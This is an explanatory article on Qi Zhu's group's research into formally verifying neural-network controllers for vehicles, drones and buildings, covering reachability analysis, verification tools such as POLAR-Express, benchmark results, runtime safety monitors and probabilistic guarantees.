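# Qi Zhu on the Limits of Formally Verifying Neural-Network Controllers

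## What Zhu and his colleagues try to prove

Qi Zhu is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. His research group, the IDEAS Lab, works on learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, such as vehicles, robots, buildings and factory equipment controlled by software trained on data. With collaborators at Boston University, the University of Dayton and the University of Liverpool, Zhu has helped build a series of programs that try to prove mathematically that a machine controlled by a neural network will stay out of dangerous states. In their papers, he and his collaborators are fairly open about where such proofs stop working.

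In *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (January 2021), Zhu, Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for using neural networks as controllers. Networks may perform better than controllers that engineers derive from equations, and they spare engineers from building a physical model, which is complex, costly and easy to get wrong. The second advantage is lost when the controller must be formally verified, because proving anything about where a car will go requires a physical model, in the form of equations for how the car moves.

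### The closed loop

One example is adaptive cruise control, a version of which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used in *POLAR-Express* to test their verification program of the same name. One car follows another, and a network in the second car has to keep a safe distance. Sensors sample the state, which is a few numbers, such as the gap and the speeds, that describe the situation. The network turns those numbers into a control input, such as an acceleration. The car holds that input for a short fixed interval, called the control step, while both cars keep moving. Then the cycle repeats with a new sample.

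The physical process, which control engineers call the plant, follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control input. The network sets a new u at the start of every control step. The cruise-control network is tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of twenty neurons each, and the task covers fifty control steps.

The model is deterministic, so the starting state determines every later state. Verification would be easy if someone could write down the function from starting state and time to later state. Usually nobody can, because the function chains fifty evaluations of a neural network with fifty solutions of a differential equation and has no closed form.

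A real car has more in the loop than this. *Know the Unknowns*, an invited paper by Zhu, Li and colleagues from November 2020, sketches a version with a second network before the controller, which extracts the state from raw camera, lidar and radar data. The closed-loop proofs leave out this step and assume that the controller receives the state, or some known function of it.

### What "safe" means

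The 2021 paper has the formal definition. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states, W the set of disturbances that the engineer allows for, such as wind or noise, and O(t) the set of unsafe states at time t. The system is safe under a given controller if

for every x(0) in X₀ and every w in W, x(t) is not in O(t).

O depends on time because obstacles move. For the cruise-control car, X₀ might be a range of initial gaps and speeds, and O might be the set of all states in which the gap is too small.

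All the force of the definition is in the two uses of "every", and the price is that somebody has to choose the sets. They can be small. In one of the test cases that Wang and colleagues used, a quadrotor drone has to stay close to a moving reference point. The starting region is 0.025 units wide in two of the position coordinates and has no width at all in the third coordinate or in the velocities. The proof shows that the drone's offset stays within 0.32 units in each direction for thirty control steps, which comes to six seconds of flight. (The plant equation in POLAR-Express has no disturbance term w, so "every w in W" drops out of that particular theorem.)

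The definition has no end time, but the programs mostly work only up to a fixed time horizon. An invariant set, a region the system never leaves once inside, removes the need for a horizon. Wang and colleagues note that finding one is still hard for systems with many state variables and general nonlinear motion.

### Why simulation isn't enough

Engineers test such systems by running them from many starting states and checking whether anything bad happens, and they should. But testing alone cannot establish the property above, because X₀ contains infinitely many states and any set of tests samples finitely many. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six state variables already takes a million runs, and a neural network is the kind of function that might behave oddly between the tested states. Samples can support a proof only when combined with a bound on how much the outcome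 can change from one sample to the next, and finding such a bound for the whole loop is most of the problem.

The reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from X₀, also can't be computed exactly in general, because reachability for nonlinear systems is undecidable. No algorithm can always determine, for an arbitrary system and target state, whether the system can reach that state. Wang and colleagues cite this result for systems as simple as nonlinear difference equations, which update the state in discrete steps. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a book chapter with Zhu as corresponding author, point out that reachability is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, which follow linear rules but can switch abruptly between them.

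The reason is that such systems can imitate a computer, with a program's memory encoded in the state and its instructions in the update rule. Asking whether the system ever reaches a given state then amounts to asking whether a program ever halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that for all programs. The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but not a proof that a particular car keeps its distance over a particular fifty steps.

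### Set propagation

So the programs compute something too large on purpose. An overapproximation is a set that certainly contains every reachable state and usually contains some unreachable ones as well. The standard way to build one is set propagation, which goes one control step at a time:

1. Take the set of states the system could be in now. At the start this is X₀.
2. Bound the network's output: find a range that contains every control input the network could produce from any state in that set.
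3. Bound the plant's motion: find a set that contains every path the plant could follow during one control step, from any of those states and under any of those inputs. The term for this enclosure is a flowpipe.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the control step, treat it as the new current set, and go back to 2.

After the last step, the flowpipes together cover everything the system could do within the horizon.

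As an invented example, suppose the state is only the gap to the car in front, a control step lasts one second, and any gap under 17 metres is unsafe. The controller makes the gap change at a rate of −(gap − 18)/4 metres per second. A real network would be a messier function, but here the right answer is easy to check. If the gap starts between 20 and 22 metres, it shrinks towards 18 metres and never falls below it, so the car stays safe.

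Over starting gaps of 20 to 22 metres, the controller's output lies between −1 and −0.5. After one second, then, the gap is at least 20 − 1 = 19 metres and at most 22 − 0.5 = 21.5. Feed that range back in, and repeat:

| After | True range of gaps (m) | Computed range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19.5 to 21.0 | 19.0 to 21.5 |
| 2 steps | 19.1 to 20.3 | 18.1 to 21.3 |
| 3 steps | 18.8 to 19.7 | 17.3 to 21.2 |
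| 4 steps | 18.6 to 19.3 | 16.5 to 21.4 |

The true range of gaps shrinks every second, but the computed range grows because the calculation pairs the smallest gap with the fastest closing speed, which only the largest gap produces. Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error interval, are used largely to track such dependencies. The computed range stays above 17 metres for three seconds, which proves the car safe for that long, but at the fourth second its lower end falls to 16.5 metres.

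### A verdict that runs one way

At that point the verifier should report "unknown". "Unsafe" would be wrong because no actual trajectory goes below 18 metres, but the verifier can't report "safe" either, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes the spurious states from real ones. In the terms of the 2021 paper, safety of the overapproximated system is a sufficient condition for safety of the original one, but not a necessary one. Chen and colleagues say the remaining task after an "unknown" is either to refine the overapproximation until it clears the unsafe set or to find an actual execution that enters that set.

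Simulation is useful for the second option because one unsafe run proves a system unsafe, though even a million safe runs don't prove it safe. An overapproximation of the system's reachable states proves safety if it doesn't overlap the unsafe set. If it does overlap, the system could still be either safe or unsafe.

How often this matters depends heavily on the verifier. Wang and colleagues gave seven verifiers the same spacecraft-docking problem. Each had to prove that, for 120 control steps, the craft's speed would stay under a limit that tightens as it approaches its target. Three proved the property, three returned "unknown", and one crashed with a division by zero. The spacecraft, the network and the limit were identical for all seven, so the "unknown" results reflected limitations of the verifiers.

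A "yes" also depends on the software being correct. On a twelve-variable quadrotor, Wang and colleagues found that the sets computed by CORA, an established program, didn't contain the simulated trajectories, so they weren't overapproximations. They discovered this only by comparing the sets with ordinary simulations.

### Verifying the network is not verifying the system

There is a large literature on verifying neural networks by themselves, and headlines about "verified neural networks" often refer to this work. It usually takes the form of output range analysis, which bounds a network's outputs for a given range of inputs. For an image classifier, one might let every pixel change by up to some small ε and check that the lowest possible score for the correct label is still higher than the highest possible score for any other label. If it is, the classifier is robust around that image.

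For a controller, this is only step 2 of set propagation. Whether hard braking is safe depends on where the car is, how fast it is going and what the network will do a moment later. A controller could respond smoothly to small changes in its input and still steer the car into a wall. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that verifying the closed loop means capturing both the network's own behaviour and its interaction with the plant's dynamics.

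Combining a good network verifier with a good plant verifier worked poorly in the group's tests. A plot in the 2020 paper shows that with output range analysis alone, the computed set balloons within a few steps, while the group's own tool, ReachNN*, keeps it tight enough to prove that the system reaches its target. In a larger comparison from 2023, Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN, a strong network verifier, with Flow*, which encloses solutions of differential equations, and ran the pair on thirty combinations of plant and network. The pair disproved the required property in two cases and returned "unknown" in the other twenty-eight, while the researchers' own program, POLAR-Express, settled all thirty. The researchers built this simple baseline themselves, so somebody with a stake in α,β-CROWN might well have done better, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain why the pair proved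 the property in none of the thirty cases.

### Where the limits are on record

The group describes the limits of its methods across several publications. In the 2020 paper, Zhu and colleagues write that physical models both accurate and fast enough for control at runtime remain hard to create. They also report that networks whose output can change quickly as the input changes take more computation to verify and produce looser sets, and they repeat the point about computation in 2021. According to the conclusion of the POLAR-Express paper, the obstacles to scaling up are the number of state variables and the length and number of control steps. Chen and colleagues go furthest, suggesting at the end of their chapter that vehicles with neural-network perception may require giving up deterministic guarantees in favour of statistical or probabilistic ones. *Verification and Design of Robust and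 Safe Neural Network-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an eight-page paper for that September's Allerton Conference, belongs to the same line of work.

These papers have up to eleven authors each, so their judgements are best read as the group's. Zhu gives his own framing in the abstracts of two 2025 talks, *Building Safe and Robust Embodied AI Systems* (University of California, Riverside, March) and *Building Safe Embodied AI Systems* (University of British Columbia, July). Both list uncertain inputs, inaccurate models, and neural networks that are hard to analyse as difficulties. The July abstract also mentions recent work on the safety of machines driven by foundation models, the general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots, which are far larger than the cruise-control network with its sixty hidden neurons.

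## Why proofs become loose or too slow, and training networks to be easier to verify

In the car-following example, the computed range of gaps drifted about two metres from the true one in four steps. A simpler system shows how much worse this can get. Its state is a single number x, and each control step adds the control input u = −0.5x to it. Every step therefore halves the state, so a system that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

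Suppose we now bound x and u separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten steps the computed range is about ±58. This is about 59,000 times as wide as the true range, which shrinks toward zero.

As in the car-following example, the calculation includes impossible pairs, here x = 1 with u = 0.5. A useful verifier has to preserve the link between state and input from one step to the next.

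### Taylor models

One way to do this is to keep the starting state as a symbol s and write everything else in terms of it. Then u = −0.5s, the next state is 0.5s, and the state after ten steps is s/1024. The verifier substitutes the range of s only at the end.

A neural network rarely has such a simple formula. A Taylor model therefore describes it with a polynomial p(s) plus an error interval I, chosen so that the true value lies in p(s) + I for every s in the starting set. Wang and colleagues point out that p can be any polynomial approximation, not just a Taylor polynomial. The polynomial approximates how the output depends on the starting state, and the interval bounds the remaining error.

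The interval brings the problem back. Suppose the polynomial in the example misses the controller's output by up to 0.01. The polynomial part still shrinks to s/1024. But the errors have no symbol attached, so each step adds the error in x to the error in u as if the two were unrelated. At every step, the error bound is multiplied by 1.5, as before, and then increases by another 0.01. After ten steps the error interval is ±1.13, which is wider than the set the system started from. If the verifier gives the errors symbols too, they halve at each step like the other terms, and their total stays below 0.02.

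This bookkeeping takes a lot of computation. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 terms in two variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. Multiplying two of them gives a polynomial of degree eight, so the verifier cuts off the terms above a chosen degree and adds their range to the error interval. Choosing a higher degree makes the result tighter but the calculation slower.

### From ReachNN to POLAR-Express

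Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, approximated the whole controller with a Bernstein polynomial, which blends a function's values at the points of a regular grid. For one input between 0 and 1 and degree d, it is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d,k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(d,k) is the binomial coefficient. The construction needs only the network's outputs. It therefore works for networks that mix different activation functions (the nonlinear functions that neurons apply), which the rival tools Sherlock and Verisig couldn't handle.

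The polynomial also needs a guaranteed error bound, which ReachNN computes using the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. ReachNN divides the input region into small cells, compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell, and adds L times the cell's diagonal to cover the points between centres. To keep this added term below δ when each of m inputs has a range of width w, it needs about L·w·√m/δ cells per input, or (L·w·√m/δ)^m in total. With L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a single control step requires about 20,000 cells for two inputs and 1.6 billion for four.

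On a two-variable system with a mixed network, the plain interval calculation broke down after about 25 steps, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal after 35. The proof took almost ten minutes. Another run took nine hours, and ReachNN needed an hour and a half for a problem that Sherlock solved in 12 seconds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the slowness and attribute it to the number of samples.

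In 2020 the group released ReachNN*, which moved the sampling to a graphics processor and ran 7 to 422 times faster than the original. But the number of cells still grew exponentially with the number of inputs. In a later comparison, ReachNN* took between 19 minutes and almost four hours for networks controlling a system with just four state variables.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this exponential sampling by working through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. Taylor models handle weighted sums easily. The activation function takes a single number, so approximating it is a one-dimensional problem however many inputs the network has. The resulting Taylor model becomes the input to the next layer. On the same four-variable system, POLAR took 19 to 32 seconds.

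POLAR keeps the error interval small in two ways. It keeps some of the errors in symbolic form as they pass through the layers, much like the error symbols in the example above. It also computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation of each activation function and keeps whichever gives the smaller error once combined with the earlier layers. It has to try both because the approximation with the smaller error on its own can produce a larger error after the combination. In one example from the POLAR paper, it produced an error interval almost twice as wide as the other approximation did.

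POLAR-Express, the 2023 version, runs parts of the calculation in parallel and treats ReLU more precisely. ReLU is the activation function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph bends only upwards, so its Bernstein polynomial approximation never falls below it, and the gap between the two is largest at zero. The verifier can calculate that gap directly instead of estimating it from samples. On one benchmark this cut the run time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

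Wang and colleagues tested POLAR-Express on six small plants with four networks each, and on six further systems. Each of the small cases took it less than five seconds. The differences between verifiers are clearer on four of the larger problems (times in seconds for completed proofs):

| Verifier | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Attitude control | Quadrotor (QUAD20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
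| POLAR-Express | 2.8 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 529 |
| CORA | 3.7 | 33.5 | 1.9 | unsound sets |
| JuliaReach | unknown | 37.3 | 19.9 | unknown |
| RINO | 10.1 | crashed | 121 | crashed |
| Verisig 2.0 | 1,980 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| α,β-CROWN + Flow* | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control, but POLAR-Express stood out on QUAD20, a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It finished in just under nine minutes. Verisig 2.0 ran for five hours without finishing the first control step. NNV failed after one step, the α,β-CROWN combination failed after three, and JuliaReach's sets exploded in size after 25.

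### What makes a proof hard

QUAD20 was also the case that slowed POLAR-Express itself. Wang and colleagues name three obstacles to scaling. More state variables make the polynomials longer, longer control steps give the plant more time to stretch and bend the set before the next decision, and more steps give errors more chances to compound. Shortening the steps doesn't easily avoid the problem, because covering the same period then takes more of them.

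A wider starting set can also make verification slower and its bounds looser. In POLAR's quadrotor experiments, doubling the width to the largest value tested raised the run time from 396 to 1,271 seconds and made the final error interval for one state variable about 46 times wider. At that width, only the version with both refinements and degree-four polynomials completed all fifty steps.

Network size caused less trouble in these tests. Huang and colleagues varied the quadrotor's controller from two to five layers and from 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and report that POLAR scaled well with both. Chen and colleagues name network size and depth as obstacles in their book chapter, but they are discussing the analysis of networks by themselves, so the two claims are compatible. Even the largest controller tested is also tiny by the standards of modern AI, so the POLAR result is little evidence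 of what would happen with a big one.

In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), who are outside the group, ran POLAR on a two-variable system. The error interval for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The error interval for the plant's motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the looseness came from approximating the network.

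They were promoting a competing method and presumably chose an example that showed the problem clearly. But one of the POLAR group's own benchmarks uses the same plant and starting region with different networks, and there POLAR proved the required property for all four networks, in ten seconds or less each. Whether a proof succeeds can evidently depend on how the controller was trained, even when the physics is identical.

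### The field in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent round of an annual friendly competition, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five tools on twelve benchmarks, using the same hardware. POLAR took part in 2022 but was not among these five.

Other tools can now verify the quadrotor. CORA took only 30 seconds to prove that a twelve-variable version with a wide starting set reaches its target altitude. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each varying direction.

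Spacecraft docking remained unsolved in the competition, where the problem is much harder than the version in the 2023 results. The starting positions span 36 units in each direction instead of two, the starting velocities vary as well, and the network is larger. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set must matter too, since JuliaReach succeeded once its developers halved the range of velocities.

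Many short steps were also a problem. One benchmark requires a proof that a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making a decision every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. CORA proved this only after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in every direction.

Together, the tools solved only one more benchmark instance than in 2024. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The 2026 edition again used twelve benchmarks, with four tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

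### Proofs without a time limit

All of the proofs so far cover only a fixed time horizon. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE that avoids this limit. Someone first uses a logic designed for physical systems to prove that the plant stays safe forever as long as every control input comes from a permitted range that depends on the state. A network verifier then checks that the controller never leaves that range. The method doesn't compute a chain of sets, so no error builds up from step to step.

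With this method they proved safety without a time limit for some scenarios of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, and found unsafe regions in others. This answers the objection that closed-loop proofs can only cover a few seconds. But somebody has to find the permitted range and prove that it works, which is realistic for cruise control but may be very hard for a machine with complicated dynamics. The network itself must then be verified, so the obstacles that Chen and colleagues describe, size and depth, apply directly.

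### Training for verifiability

If the choice of network can decide whether a proof succeeds, it makes sense to train networks to be easier to verify. Huang and colleagues already tried this in the ReachNN paper, on a cart balancing a pendulum. The original controller had a Lipschitz constant of up to 874.5, and ReachNN's error bound became too large to be useful by the tenth of 25 steps.

They then trained a second network to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. Training minimized the average difference between the two networks' outputs on sampled states, plus a penalty proportional to an upper bound on the new network's Lipschitz constant. They computed this bound by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch an input. The new network's constant was at most 14.7, about sixty times smaller than the first network's. ReachNN's cell formula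 implies that a reduction of that size means about 12 million times fewer cells in four dimensions, for the same region and precision.

The new controller behaved much like the old one in simulation, and the computed sets became far tighter. ReachNN* later included distillation as an option, which made it possible to prove properties for which the result had previously been "unknown". Any such proof applies only to the new network, so an engineer has to replace the original with it.

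Tian and colleagues changed the network's structure instead. They added a layer at the front that rounds each state to a box on a fixed grid, so every state in a box produces the same control input. The verifier can then compute one output per box and doesn't have to approximate the network. The number of boxes can multiply from step to step, so the method merges neighbouring boxes, which makes the proof somewhat looser. Tian and colleagues report that the modified networks earned about the same reward in training as ordinary ones, on tasks with two to six state variables.

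The 2025 competition provides independent evidence that training affects how easy a controller is to verify. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. The first had standard training, and the second learned from sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 423 seconds and the second in 2. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the second.

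### Putting the verifier inside the training loop

In these approaches, training makes a proof more likely, but nobody knows whether the proof will succeed until the verifier runs. *Design-while-verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the verifier's results during training. The verifier computes the reachable set for the current controller, and the program measures how far that set is from the unsafe states and how close it comes to the goal. The program then changes the controller's parameters slightly, runs the verifier again and compares the distances. The differences give an approximate gradient, an estimate of which parameter changes would help most. Training follows these estimates until the proof succeeds.

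When this process succeeds, the resulting controller already has its proof. In experiments with conventional and neural-network controllers, the method was more likely to find a provably safe design than training first and verifying afterwards.

But this makes the verifier's speed more important. A single QUAD20 proof takes POLAR-Express 529 seconds, and a controller of that size has about 9,300 parameters. Estimating one gradient by changing them one at a time would take 57 days of computing. Changing them all at once in a random direction needs only a few runs, but the estimate is much noisier. At the start of training, the reachable set of a bad controller may also grow so quickly that the measured distances carry little information.

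Faster verifiers that supply exact gradients would help. One 2025 competitor, immrax, can supply them and verified cruise control in 0.07 seconds. However, it modeled the network as updating the control input continuously instead of once per control step. This simplification can change the result: on a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation, while the other tools that solved the problem proved safety.

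The other open question is how much performance the controller loses. A small Lipschitz constant prevents a controller from reacting sharply, but some tasks require sharp reactions, such as braking hard just before a boundary. Someone has to choose the weight on the penalty, which sets the balance between ease of verification and performance. The evidence that little performance is lost is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one pendulum in the 2019 paper and from Tian and colleagues' small benchmarks.

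A controller trained for robustness can still be unsafe. The 2025 competition included a double pendulum with a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, and set tighter limits for the more robust one. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that the more robust controller violated those limits.

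## Uncertain models and unknown environments: runtime checks and probabilistic guarantees

POLAR-Express took nine minutes to verify a quadrotor modeled as a system of equations with twelve state variables. The result holds for a real drone only if the equations match the drone, outside influences stay within the assumed bound, and the controller receives the true state and finishes each calculation on time. The proof assumes all four conditions, so if any of them fails, the drone can crash even though the proof is correct.

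### What a proof takes as given

The physical models that Zhu and colleagues called hard to build have to be accurate and also fast enough for control at runtime, and these requirements conflict. A car model that includes tyre flex is more accurate, but a controller that has to look several seconds ahead at every step may not have time to solve it. Buildings have the same problem. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient and assured reinforcement learning-based building HVAC control with heterogeneous expert-guided training*, a paper on heating and cooling from Zhu's group, that detailed building models are costly to develop and slow to run. The simpler models that engineers often already have aren't accurate enough to train a good controller.

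If a model's equations are never wrong by more than a known amount, an engineer can add that amount to the disturbance bound, the set W in the formal definition of safety. But the engineer has to know the amount, and a larger W makes the reachable set larger and the proof harder. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues listed the sources of error in a connected car: the environment, the sensors, the perception, planning and control algorithms, the actuators, the computer hardware and software, and the radio links to other vehicles. They wrote that the uncertainty of perception networks is very difficult to estimate and bound in general, because so many scenarios can occur on the road.

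A proof about the controller also does little good if the controller gets the wrong state. Chen and colleagues describe an attack, designed by other researchers, that uses a road patch resembling ordinary dirt to mislead a car's perception network. The car can leave its lane within a second. To counter such attacks, Chen and colleagues estimate how uncertain the perception network is and make the planner and controller more cautious accordingly. This reduced the effect of attacks by up to 90% on the lane-centering system of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance product. The method is useful, but it doesn't give a verifier a guaranteed limit on how wrong the perception network's output can be.

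The group has done more to make the timing assumption provable. It uses "weakly-hard" constraints, under which a task may miss at most m deadlines in any K consecutive runs. To prove safety under such a constraint, Zhu and colleagues look for a set of starting states from which the system stays safe for K steps and ends back inside the set. Repeating the argument shows that the system stays safe indefinitely. Their first method needed stability parameters that are hard to obtain, and its results were often too conservative, so they developed a second that searches a grid of states. In the 2021 paper, they report that safety can often still be proved when several on-time runs follow every missed deadline, but is much harder to prove when misses can be consecutive.

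Engineers still have to ensure that the computer meets the constraint. According to the 2020 paper, standard neural-network software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch runs tasks one after another without priorities, so the worst-case response time can become unpredictably long.

### Checking while the system runs

An offline proof has to cover every starting state and every allowed disturbance. Checking only the current state of a running machine is much easier. Runtime assurance takes advantage of this by letting an unverified controller operate the machine while a monitor checks the state, and switching to a trusted controller when necessary.

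The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely on a running system. It pairs a high-performance controller with a safety controller that can stabilize the plant within a known region of states. In 2020 Phan and others used a neural network as the high-performance controller in a design called Neural Simplex. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) also discusses Distributed Simplex, in which each of several machines runs its own check. Safety then also depends on how the machines interact, which is much harder to reason about.

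The great attraction is that the proof only has to cover the trusted safety controller and the rule for switching to it, so nobody has to verify the neural network and its size doesn't matter. But Zhu and colleagues warn that frequent switching can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. Chen and colleagues add that engineers often design the safety controller from a conservative model, that it performs worse than the learned one, and that it may need a lot of computation. Some of them have therefore used the safety controller's interventions as training data to repair the learned controller, so that it needs fewer interventions.

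Simplex is still a standard proposal. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts a Simplex layer between large general-purpose networks and the machines they control. It also points out that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant part of the state. For example, a monitor that reads only speed and distance can't detect ice.

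### The strengthened safe set

Zhu's group first used this kind of check to save energy. Engineers design safe controllers for the worst case, so the controllers often act when there is no need to. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, asked when a system can skip a control step and apply zero input instead. They define three sets of states, each inside the one before:

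- The safe set X contains every state that is acceptable right now.
- The robust invariant set X_I contains states from which the trusted controller can keep the system in X_I forever, under any disturbance in W.
- The strengthened safe set X′ contains the states in X_I from which the system will still be in X_I after one step of zero input.

At every control step, the monitor reads the state. Inside X′, a decision function decides whether to skip the step. Outside X′, the trusted controller must act. The safety proof is short. A step from X′ ends in X_I by the definition of X′, and a step from the rest of X_I also ends in X_I because the trusted controller is acting. The system therefore never leaves X_I with any decision function, even a badly trained neural network.

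Huang and colleagues informally describe the strengthened safe set as the states where the system "can accept any control input" for one step. Their formal definition covers only zero input and the trusted controller's own input. The difference matters if the alternative to the trusted controller is a neural network that might produce any input, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose the state is a number x, and the next state is x + u + w, where u is the control input and w is a disturbance. The system is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. The input can't exceed 0.3 in size, and the engineer assumes the disturbance can't exceed 0.1 in size. The trusted controller applies u = −0.3x, so the next state is 0.7x + w. If x is in the safe range, the next state is at most 0.8 in size, so the whole safe range is invariant.

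An unknown controller could push outward with the full 0.3. The state is guaranteed to stay within 1 only if |x| + 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ 1 at the start of the step, so |x| can be at most 0.6. If the only alternative to the trusted controller is zero input, the limit is 0.9.

An offline proof that arbitrary inputs are harmless would fail here, because an outward push at x = 1 immediately takes the state out of the safe range. The monitor only has to rule out such an exit from the current state, so it can let the unknown controller act whenever |x| is at most 0.6. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2021 that basing skipping decisions on the real-time state makes the system much less pessimistic than offline worst-case analysis.

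Suppose w can actually reach 0.2. At x = 0.6 the monitor still allows any input, and the next state can be 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is unsafe. The limit should have been 0.5, but the monitor uses the same wrong bound on w as the offline model. A sensor error has a similar effect. If the monitor reads 0.6 when x is really 0.65, the next state can be 1.05 even if the disturbance stays within its assumed bound.

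The trusted controller alone would have handled the stronger disturbance, since from x = 1 it leads to at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The monitor used that margin to allow the other controller more actions. A runtime check can therefore make a system less tolerant of model error than the trusted controller alone, even though both come with a proof.

### Results on cruise control

Huang and colleagues tested their method on simulated adaptive cruise control. The state consists of the following car's speed and its gap to the car in front, which has to stay between 120 and 180 units. The trusted controller plans ten steps ahead at every control step and leaves room for disturbances. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) decides when to skip.

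In 500 simulated drives of 100 steps each, the system skipped the trusted controller in an average of 79.4 steps. It used 23.83% less fuel than running the trusted controller at every step. A simple rule that skips whenever the state is inside X′ saved 16.28%, about two thirds as much, without any learning. In further tests, the savings grew when the front car's speed varied over a narrower range.

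Computing time fell by about 60%. The trusted controller took 0.12 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.02 seconds for the safety check and the network together. But the control step in this model is 0.1, presumably seconds, so the trusted controller took longer than one step on the desktop computer used in the experiment. A real car couldn't wait for the result as the simulator does. Better code or hardware would probably solve this, but the safety theorem already assumes that the trusted controller finishes in time.

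The theorem also assumes that the front car's speed stays between 30 and 50. If the front car brakes to a standstill, it violates this disturbance bound, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the cars won't collide. Finally, the method covers only linear plants, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the input and the disturbance. Huang and colleagues leave more complex systems to future work.

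### Switching between neural controllers

The group soon extended the idea to plants with several neural-network controllers and no conventional one to fall back on. As Chen and colleagues explain, each controller gets its own invariant set. If the current state is in the sets of two controllers, either one is safe to use, and a network trained by reinforcement learning picks the one that should use less energy. If the state is in only one set, that set's controller has to act. The acting controller keeps the state in its own set, so at least one controller is always safe to use at the next step.

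Finding the invariant sets is the hard part. The method divides the state space into small regions and replaces each network with a Bernstein polynomial in each region, treating the approximation error as an additional disturbance. It then uses optimization to search for an invariant set of the resulting polynomial system. In two case studies, one of them cruise control, the approach gave the best combination of safety and energy use among the methods compared.

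The method loses a major advantage of Simplex, though, because every controller now needs its own analysis. Large networks and plants with many state variables are therefore a problem again.

### Shields for buildings

These methods all assume a known plant model and disturbance bound. Xu and colleagues wanted a runtime check for buildings, where often no good model exists. They note that most "shields", their term for checks that override a learned controller, need a fully known model of the environment.

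Their own shield uses a rougher model that predicts the next indoor temperature and the worst-case temperature over the next few steps. If a prediction falls outside the comfortable range, the shield adjusts the controller's output and tries again. In experiments this reduced how often the temperature left the range, but there is no proof that it always will, because the prediction can be wrong. Accepting that risk seems sensible for room temperature, since a mistake usually causes only discomfort.

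Another group, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), did obtain a certificate for a building controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. They trained a neural network first, then used its Lipschitz constant to check that the temperatures would never leave the permitted range, and they report a safety margin of 2.003°C. But any such invariance argument needs a description of how the rooms gain and lose heat, and the margin is only as reliable as that description.

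### Accepting a probability

Chen and colleagues suggest giving up deterministic guarantees for vehicles with neural-network perception because the problem is high-dimensional. The cruise-control car has a few state variables, while a camera image has a number for every pixel, often millions, and nobody has a usable equation for how those pixel values change as a car drives down a street.

One alternative is statistical model checking, which simulates the system many times and infers a bound on the probability of failure. The number of dimensions matters much less here, but Chen and colleagues point out that the method often needs many simulations and a lot of time. If n independent runs are all safe, the failure probability is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in a million drives therefore takes about three million simulated drives without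 a failure. Chen and colleagues suggest approximately tracking how the probability distribution over states changes from step to step, which might need fewer simulations. All these simulations still need a simulator that resembles the real world.

### Soft barriers

*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the environment's equations are known. Its method trains a model of the environment and a controller together. Zhu's group presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023.

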